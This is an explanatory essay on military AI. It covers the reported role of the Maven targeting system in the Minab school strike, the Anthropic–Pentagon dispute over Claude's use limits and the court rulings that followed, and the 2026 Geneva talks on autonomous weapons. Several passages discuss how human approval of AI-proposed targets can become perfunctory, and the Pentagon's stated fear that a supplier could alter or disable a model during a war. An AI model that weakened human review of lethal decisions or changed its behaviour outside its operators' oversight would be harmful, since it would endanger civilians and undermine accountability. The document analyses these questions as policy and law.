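On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, southern Iran. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. President Trump publicly blamed Iran while his government was still investigating.

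The explanation for the strike comes from officials who spoke to reporters, not from a published finding. In September 2026, people involved in an internal Pentagon review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI had contributed. The Ukrainian magazine Focus, which summarised Bloomberg's investigation, identifies the AI system as Maven. Newsweek adds that the military ignored warnings. Erfan's headline says that the Pentagon blamed AI, but his text lists AI as one of several causes.

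In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the Pentagon had put off part of this work. Investigators began interviewing service members in March, but the Pentagon had released no findings by 26 November. The public therefore does not know whether Maven proposed the school as a target, whether planners had chosen it from an old file before the war, or who approved the strike.

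Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Outsiders cannot check this while the review is secret. The statement may be true in the narrow sense that software has not malfunctioned if it correctly displays an outdated record, but a polished display can make an old record look current.

The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. It is believable that he did not know, because evidence in Anthropic's later lawsuit shows that the company cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude. So Anthropic also has no direct way of finding out whether the Pentagon keeps to its contract. The military also says that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox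 News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

Old data can cause such a mistake without any AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because planners had misidentified the building as a Yugoslav arms agency and their databases did not show that the embassy had moved there. If the reports about Minab are right, the strongest argument against Maven is that it helped a reduced staff process so many targets that nobody caught the same kind of error.

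### Why Maven is not an autonomous weapon

Maven falls outside the usual definitions of an autonomous weapon because it only proposes targets. A person selects them, in the legal sense, and a crew fires. A Tomahawk that flies to coordinates chosen by planners does not select its target either. Neither the Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons nor a ban on them would therefore apply to the strike on Minab as officials have described it.

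If the approval step were removed and Maven sent its proposals straight to a launcher, the combination would select and engage targets without an operator, even with the same software and missile. The working text in Geneva already covers combinations of weapons and other components. CSIS's proposal to treat the connecting software as a weapon system would also cover this case.

Maven also influences decisions that people still formally make, because it affects which of thousands of objects an analyst looks at, in what order and with what label. A wrong label may pass several checks if each person assumes that someone else has examined it.

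### How much an approval is worth

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but each decision could have taken longer because many people work at once and planners prepare files on fixed targets long before a war. Twenty people on duty around the clock, each checking different targets, would have about 29 minutes per target. Erfan writes that the software did work that used to take human analysts hours. If that work took three hours per target, the same list would take 3,000 hours, or 375 people each working an eight-hour shift. Nobody can tell from the total whether the approvals were careless without knowing how many people checked the targets in Iran and how much they had done beforehand.

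More direct evidence of hurried approval comes from Gaza. In *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972, Abraham (2024) quoted intelligence officers who said they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a man whom software had marked as a militant. They mainly checked that the target was male, though they knew that the software was wrong about one time in ten. This check would miss almost every man the software had wrongly marked. The Israeli army replied that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

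More time would help only if the people checking a target had information that the software lacked. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had almost no such information. If the pictures of Minab were too old to show the school, an analyst could have studied them for an hour without finding it. One recent picture, or a call to someone who knew the town, might have revealed it.

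Supporters of decision-support software can fairly argue that it could supply such information. A program could compare old and new images of every target and warn that a playground had appeared, which a tired analyst might miss. This would require buying the new images, building the warning and keeping enough staff to act on it. Erfan reports that before the war the Pentagon had "gutted" its office for protecting civilians.

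### Anthropic's two exceptions

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history of the contract dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than it gave ordinary customers, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger when it gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

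That autumn, the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new platform and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write a similar term into every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

Amodei (2026) gave his reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. (The Department of War is the administration's name for the Pentagon.) On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with AI, which can combine scattered, individually harmless records into a picture of anyone's life. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was more limited. He wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's AI was too unreliable for them and that proper safeguards did not exist. He had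 offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but it had not accepted.

The Pentagon's main argument was that a supplier should not add restrictions to those in the law. Hegseth accused the company of seeking "veto power" over military operations. Thayer (2026) argues more calmly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that commanders face uncertainty if the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful uses of it. Thayer works for a think tank close to the administration and filed a court brief supporting the Pentagon.

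Two episodes made the Pentagon more suspicious. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. An unnamed company executive also asked a contractor about the use of Anthropic's technology in an operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei later assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

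If Michael's account of the December meeting is accurate, he had a reasonable complaint, because no commander wants to call a company during an attack. But the limits existed only in the contract. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not change or shut down a model once it was on the Pentagon's systems.

### From a deadline to a blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to make it supply Claude without its limits. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. He refused on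 26 February.

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred companies that do business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments. The war on Iran began the following day, during the phase-out, which explains how Maven could still have been running Claude.

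Michael justified the designation in a four-page memo dated 2 March, warning that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war. This is the reverse of the danger in *Colossus*, where nobody can switch off a military computer. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

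### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws, and it won in one court and lost in the other.

| | Law of 2010 (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Law of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
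| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Effect | Sets aside the designation and the wider bans | Lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its supply chain |

In California, Judge Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a hearing. She noted that Hegseth had attacked the company's "arrogance" and "rhetoric" in his announcement, and that the government still wanted to work with Anthropic on a newer model, Mythos. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

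The appeals judges in Washington had refused in April to suspend the second designation. The order quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) calls Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses the "impetus" for that designation. A Congressional Research Service note from April describes the judges' decision as undoing an earlier injunction by Lin, but the decision concerned a different law, and the government was still complying with her injunction in August.

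In September the majority accepted that Anthropic's motives might be "noble" but held that they did not matter under the 2018 law. Anthropic shapes how Claude behaves each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot use old versions forever. The judges also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes the dissent by Judge Karen Henderson, who thought the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

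Judge Lin is right that Anthropic could not stop Claude in the middle of an operation, and the majority in Washington is right that it could train the next version to refuse certain tasks. But every AI company trains its own models, so Anthropic's competitors pose the same risk. Anthropic differed from them in having openly told the Pentagon what it would not permit. Henderson's reading gives companies a better reason to be candid, because under the majority's reading a supplier that states its limits may be blacklisted for them.

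Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. The company argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided whether to do so by early December. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it, but Lin's ruling prevents it from banning those contractors from all other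 business with Anthropic.

### What "fully autonomous" meant

Amodei used "fully autonomous" for weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely", with software choosing and attacking the target. He supported "partially autonomous" weapons, such as those in Ukraine. Under this definition, Phalanx would probably not be fully autonomous, because a sailor can stop it. It is still autonomous under the Pentagon's directive. The contract's phrase, "lethal autonomous warfare", is vaguer and could also cover software in a data centre that assigns targets to ordinary drones.

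The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it did not want to use AI "to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement". The Pentagon counts a commander's decision to launch a weapon as human involvement, so Parnell's statement would not rule out Horowitz's missile, which finds its own target beyond radio contact. Anthropic's prohibition would cover that missile. Both sides could therefore tell the public that they opposed weapons that operate without human involvement and still disagree about the missile.

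The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over whether the military could use Claude in autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) found that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude, or any other leading AI model, in such a weapon. The published record does not show whether officials wanted to keep that option open or cared only about the principle that suppliers do not set limits.

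### A chatbot in a weapon

A language model such as Claude takes in text and images and produces text, including code and instructions to other software. It could contribute to an autonomous weapon in at least three ways: by writing software for a drone, by directing drones from a distance, or by running on the drone itself. Running on the drone is the least practical if the drone is small, because large models need far more computing power than it can carry. A model that only summarises reports for a Maven analyst does none of these things.

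Some news reports blurred these differences. China Daily's *Court rebuffs Anthropic in AI battle with Pentagon* (2026) described a dispute over how the Pentagon could deploy the "Claude chatbot in fully autonomous weapons", which suggests that the chatbot would run on board the weapon. ASIS International's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails* referred to using Claude "to create" such weapons, which makes it sound more like a design tool. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reported that the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's models for autonomous weapons and surveillance, although the Pentagon had denied this and asked for the right to use them for any lawful purpose.

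The German broadcaster DW was more careful, reporting a fear that the technology "could be used" in such weapons and Amodei's view that AI was too unreliable to power them without a human in ultimate control. Four reports are too few to judge how the press as a whole covered the dispute. Some of the vagueness also came from Anthropic, since Amodei wrote of AI systems that would "power" fully autonomous weapons without explaining what a language model would do in one.

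## The treaty talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons at the CCW since 2014, when they held their first informal meeting of experts. In 2016 they decided to set up the Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and in 2019 the group adopted eleven guiding principles, including that people cannot hand over responsibility for obeying the laws of war to machines. In 2023 the CCW's parties asked the group for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be binding. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, then led three years of work on a draft known as the rolling text. The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026, and in November the CCW's 128 parties agreed to keep drafting for two more years but did not settle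 whether the result would be a treaty.

### Definitions that leave out every weapon in service

A treaty limits only the weapons its definition covers, so its scope depends on the kind of machine the drafters have in mind. China's 2018 definition describes a machine that cannot be stopped and that learns "in a way exceeding human expectations". Britain's former definition describes one that can understand "higher-level intent". Both machines would have to be very advanced. The table applies these two definitions and three less demanding ones to a naval gun, a radar-hunting drone and two kinds of self-guiding drone.

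| Definition | Phalanx | Harpy | Drone that follows a target its pilot marked | Drone that searches an area for targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2018 | No | No | No | No |
| Britain, formerly | No | No | No | No |
| Pentagon | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Red Cross | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Geneva experts, September 2026 | Arguable | Yes | No | Yes |

The quadcopters that a Ukrainian manufacturer says killed soldiers near Bakhmut would meet half of the Chinese definition, because nobody could call them off. But nothing suggests that they learned new abilities in flight.

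A ban based on the Chinese or British definition would therefore not require its signatories to give up any weapons they own. It would still have some value, because a machine that rewrites its own mission would be worth banning early, as the CCW's parties did in 1995 with blinding laser weapons, before they were in common use. But a treaty with only this definition would have no rules for the weapons that armies already use.

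A treaty can define a weapon in order to regulate it rather than ban it. This answers the usual objection that a broad definition would outlaw useful defences such as Phalanx. Stop Killer Robots (2025), the campaign's statement to the experts, asked for a broad description so that states could write both prohibitions and positive obligations within it. Phalanx could then fall under the treaty and stay legal, subject to rules that most navies probably follow already. The rolling text of December 2025 also allowed for certain types of system to be excluded later.

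### The description adopted in September

The experts' report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a set of weapons and other technology "operating together". With no operator stepping in, the system can find a target, choose it and attack it "in a way that results in loss of life". The system does not have to be intelligent or able to learn. The experts adopted the description by consensus, so China did not block it. It is not binding, and governments can reopen it in the next round of talks.

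The reference to loss of life makes Phalanx a doubtful case. The gun normally destroys missiles, which have nobody on board, but it can hit a crewed aircraft, as one on a Japanese ship did in 1996.

The legal scholar Aurel Sari examines the rest of the wording in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which Sari takes to mean that the weapon could not work without them. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not count as part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without it. The chair told delegates that "operating together" meant the same thing. Sari doubts this, because in a military network one sensor may spot a target, a program elsewhere may confirm it, and another unit may fire. The combination can change from one attack to the next, so nobody could list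 the weapon's parts in advance.

Read literally, the new wording could make a surveillance sensor part of an autonomous weapon merely because it can supply data to one. The sensor's owner might then have to put it through a legal review, which is a real drawback of a broad definition, but a much smaller one than having to give up the weapon. The broad definition would also make it harder for a government to avoid the rules by splitting a weapon into a targeting program and a separate launcher.

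### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

The leading proposal in Geneva, often called the two-tier approach, would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict how armed forces use the others. In the December 2025 draft, the prohibitions were weaker than the restrictions because they covered only weapons that the laws of war already forbid: those that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate, or have effects that their users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. Repeating these rules for autonomous weapons may help the lawyers who review them, but a government could keep any weapon that its own lawyers had properly approved.

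CCW GGE on LAWS was more specific about restrictions. It would have had states limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. States were also to ensure that a weapon could not significantly change its mission without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning", and that people could deactivate it in time or that it would destroy or disable itself. These last two measures address two traits in China's definition, that the weapon learns and that it cannot be stopped. The draft treats both traits as dangers to guard against, and a weapon can be autonomous without either.

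The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes two additions in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). One would ban autonomous weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", language close to the landmine treaty's description of an anti-personnel mine. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not put civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers at significant risk. It also expects that police forces might adopt these weapons and that armed groups would get hold of them.

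Its other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, radars and warships, whose status does not depend on how they are being used at the time. As an example of what could otherwise go wrong, the ICRC describes a civilian bus that an army borrows to move troops and then returns. The bus is a lawful target while it carries the soldiers and is protected afterwards, but it looks the same to a sensor both times.

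Under these two rules Phalanx would remain legal, and so would Harpy if its users could control its effects, because missiles and military radars are military by nature. A drone that searches for tanks might also be legal in the right place. The Bakhmut quadcopters would be illegal if they targeted soldiers as their maker described, and an army could not send a drone to search a city for propane tanks. The Red Cross proposal therefore meets the objection about useful defences fairly well. An army that wants cheap drones that can attack infantry without a pilot would find it much harder to accept.

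Neither addition was in the draft report that the experts received in July 2026. The December text had a clause limiting the weapons to "military objects", but the July draft did not. In January, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) had objected that the draft at that time required states to ensure human judgment and control but did not clearly ban weapons that inherently lack them.

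### What "control" would require

The drafters had combined the campaigners' preferred word, "control", with the American one, "judgement", in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In March 2026 the American delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). American diplomats defend the flexibility of the Pentagon's own standard. They also argue that existing law already demands human judgement and that a stricter rule would put law-abiding forces at a disadvantage against enemies who ignored it. More than 70 states backed a binding standard of control at the March session.

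The United Nations' automatic transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records part of the argument at the final session, held from 31 August to 4 September. One proposal would have required people to "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation". Singapore's delegate said this seemed to "contradict the very notion of autonomy" and gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a person could hardly intervene meaningfully. The timing of Phalanx supports the delegate's point about air defence.

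The Red Cross delegate offered a way around the difficulty by agreeing with Switzerland, Ireland and France that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. For example, a captain can control the effects of automatic fire before any missile appears by allowing it only while the sea and sky around the ship are clear. Canada also accepted that control could be direct or indirect, and could come before or during an attack. Bangladesh was wary of indirect control because it could make human involvement "merely remote or procedural". That worry is justified, because crews approved Patriot's mistakes in 2003.

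The delegates also argued about the chair's suggestion to replace "human judgment and control" with "control and human judgment". In the new order, "human" no longer applies to "control", so a timer or a programmed boundary could count as control. Israel welcomed the change because the old phrase "strongly invites" people to think that someone must supervise the weapon continuously. Britain agreed, calling human mechanisms of control "only one facet" of what might be needed. Greece preferred the original but could accept the new order because the rest of the paragraph made clear that humans exercise the control.

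Even if the group had adopted the paragraph that afternoon, participants would still have disagreed about what it required. The Red Cross insisted that all the listed measures of control were obligatory, even if their details varied from weapon to weapon. Canada's delegate said the same measures were neither existing nor cumulative obligations.

### The safeguards that came and went

An early version of the draft required the effects of autonomous weapons to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using them. Human Rights Watch complained in January that the drafters had deleted this requirement. By July, the draft report again included a provision with the same four criteria.

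On the last day of the September session, American and Russian diplomats pushed through the removal of a requirement that the weapons operate predictably and reliably, according to a Washington Post investigation. They also had references to ethics removed, along with a requirement that people review military targets identified by AI before a strike. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) and Tan's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, both summarise the investigation.

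Citing documents and three people familiar with the talks, the newspaper reported that the changes were made in a closed meeting, after the UN had switched off its cameras and campaigners had left. The United States and Russia had each brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice the size of other delegations, and smaller countries struggled to keep up with the edits.

The group's working rule made a last-day rewrite possible. The December text states that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so a delegation could go months without objecting to a sentence and then reject it on the final afternoon. Other governments then had to accept the weaker text or end three years of work without a report.

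Tan also repeats the newspaper's observation that the Pentagon's own directive contains several provisions similar to the deleted ones. American officials are unlikely to have considered all these safeguards unworkable if their own department had been following them since 2023. They may have wanted to keep such provisions out of a treaty because the Pentagon was then rewriting its directive. The Pentagon can change a directive by itself, but it would need the consent of other governments to change a treaty.

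In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged that the final report did not show all the progress made but was still a sufficient basis for negotiations. Automated Decision Research, the campaign's monitoring project, counted 76 states that wanted to negotiate on the basis of the draft in *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Those states had endorsed versions from before the September rewrite, so the figure does not show how many were satisfied with the final text.

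### A week of shrinking verbs

The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November. Supporters of a treaty had reason to be hopeful, because on 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly had voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations". The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes the vote and a plan by Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru for 15 days of negotiation in each of the next two years, ending with a draft protocol. A protocol is a binding addition to the CCW, which has five. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a draft finished sooner, in 2027.

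Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist describes the 98 as states that either supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Red Cross also wanted binding rules, with negotiations starting in 2027. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia contended that existing law already governs autonomous weapons and cited an earlier paper in which it had asked for a balance between humanitarian concerns and states' defence interests.

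The CCW decides by consensus, so any one party could block the proposal, even against a majority like the one in the General Assembly. Russia used the rule from the first morning, when it blocked the agenda. Løvold (2026) had reported the day before, in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, that diplomats expected Russia to object to letting observers such as the European Union speak.

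The table follows the wording of the mandate, mostly as reported in Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

| Date | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October | Start negotiations | A draft protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday 19 November | "Negotiate", or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol", or an "instrument or instruments" |
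| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus" | "An instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus" | "An instrument" |

Nobody seemed sure what a framework protocol was, since the CCW is itself a framework to which states attach protocols. Russia's chief delegate reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow that would let him agree to any negotiations. Much of this is second-hand, because the meeting was closed, and Løvold openly favours a treaty. He blames both Russia and the United States in his headline, though in his account Russia made the final objections. The American delegation had little need to object while Russia was doing so.

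Under the final mandate, the expert group will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding. The Swiss government called this "a significant step forward" in a statement reprinted in Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The mandate goes further than the previous one, which required only elements of an instrument. But treaty supporters lost the promise to negotiate, the word "protocol" and the mention of prohibitions, and any party can still block a binding text once it is drafted. The Red Cross said it regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate. Max Tegmark, whose institute paid for *Slaughterbots*, called the result "an empty agreement".

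Each party to the CCW chooses which protocols to join, so the United States and Russia could have kept their own weapons out of a binding protocol by not joining it. By opposing the protocol, they also stopped the other parties from using this forum to set a standard by which the world might judge those weapons.

### What held up agreement

The consensus rule is the immediate reason there was no mandate for a treaty, since a large majority wanted one and would have won a vote. The rule also encouraged the majority to spend the night weakening its proposal in the hope of satisfying two governments. The CCW's parties last adopted a new protocol in 2003. The rule allows governments to block a mandate, but it does not explain why they wanted to.

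Military interests best explain the resistance to limits on autonomous weapons. American diplomats say that fixed standards could needlessly restrict legitimate military capabilities, and Russia wants its defence interests weighed against humanitarian ones. Security fears add to the resistance. Al-Monitor (2026) notes that several European countries had recently withdrawn from the landmine ban because they felt threatened by Russia. If governments want back a weapon they had already given up, others are unlikely to give up a new one during a drone war.

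Confused terms caused trouble, but probably less than military interest did. Singapore seemed sincere in objecting to a sentence that would have made fast air defence impossible, and it offered to help rewrite it. Israel's point about "human judgment and control" was also a fair reading of ambiguous English. Clearer drafting might win over governments like Singapore's, but it would not have been enough in November, because Russia still refused to negotiate even after the experts had agreed on a description that did not mention conscious or self-improving machines.

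Russia has consistently opposed a treaty, and its record suggests that its view of autonomous weapons makes little difference to that position. In 2017 its ambassador dismissed the weapons as distant science fiction, too far off to regulate. By the summer of 2026 Russian forces had apparently sent drones with no radio link to find targets in Ukraine, and Russia's delegates in Geneva argued instead that existing law was enough.

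Verification is harder to assess. Ford pointed out that a permitted weapon and a forbidden one might differ only in their software. That gives every government a reason to suspect that its rivals would cheat, which supports the American argument about enemies who ignore the rules. But the speakers from Greece, Panama, Singapore, Bangladesh, Britain, the Red Cross and Canada did not mention verification in the September exchange on control. The CCW's existing protocols have no inspectors, so its parties have accepted limits that nobody could fully check, though verification may matter more once there is a ban.

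None of those seven speakers mentioned films or science fiction either. Panama's delegate spoke of a "dangerous moral red line", but she also pointed out that the weapons were already in use, and she wanted human control partly so that a court could decide who was responsible for a war crime. Films may still have influenced the delegates' governments, but the afternoon's debate shows that by 2026 diplomats could argue at length about autonomous weapons in terms of air defence, legal reviews and the order of two nouns.

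Løvold concludes that supporters of a treaty will have to pursue it outside the CCW, as campaigners did for landmines and cluster munitions. Such a treaty could pass by majority vote and could include the Red Cross's ban on targeting people. The United States and Russia would probably not join, though the treaty might make their weapons harder to sell and their allies more reluctant to use them.
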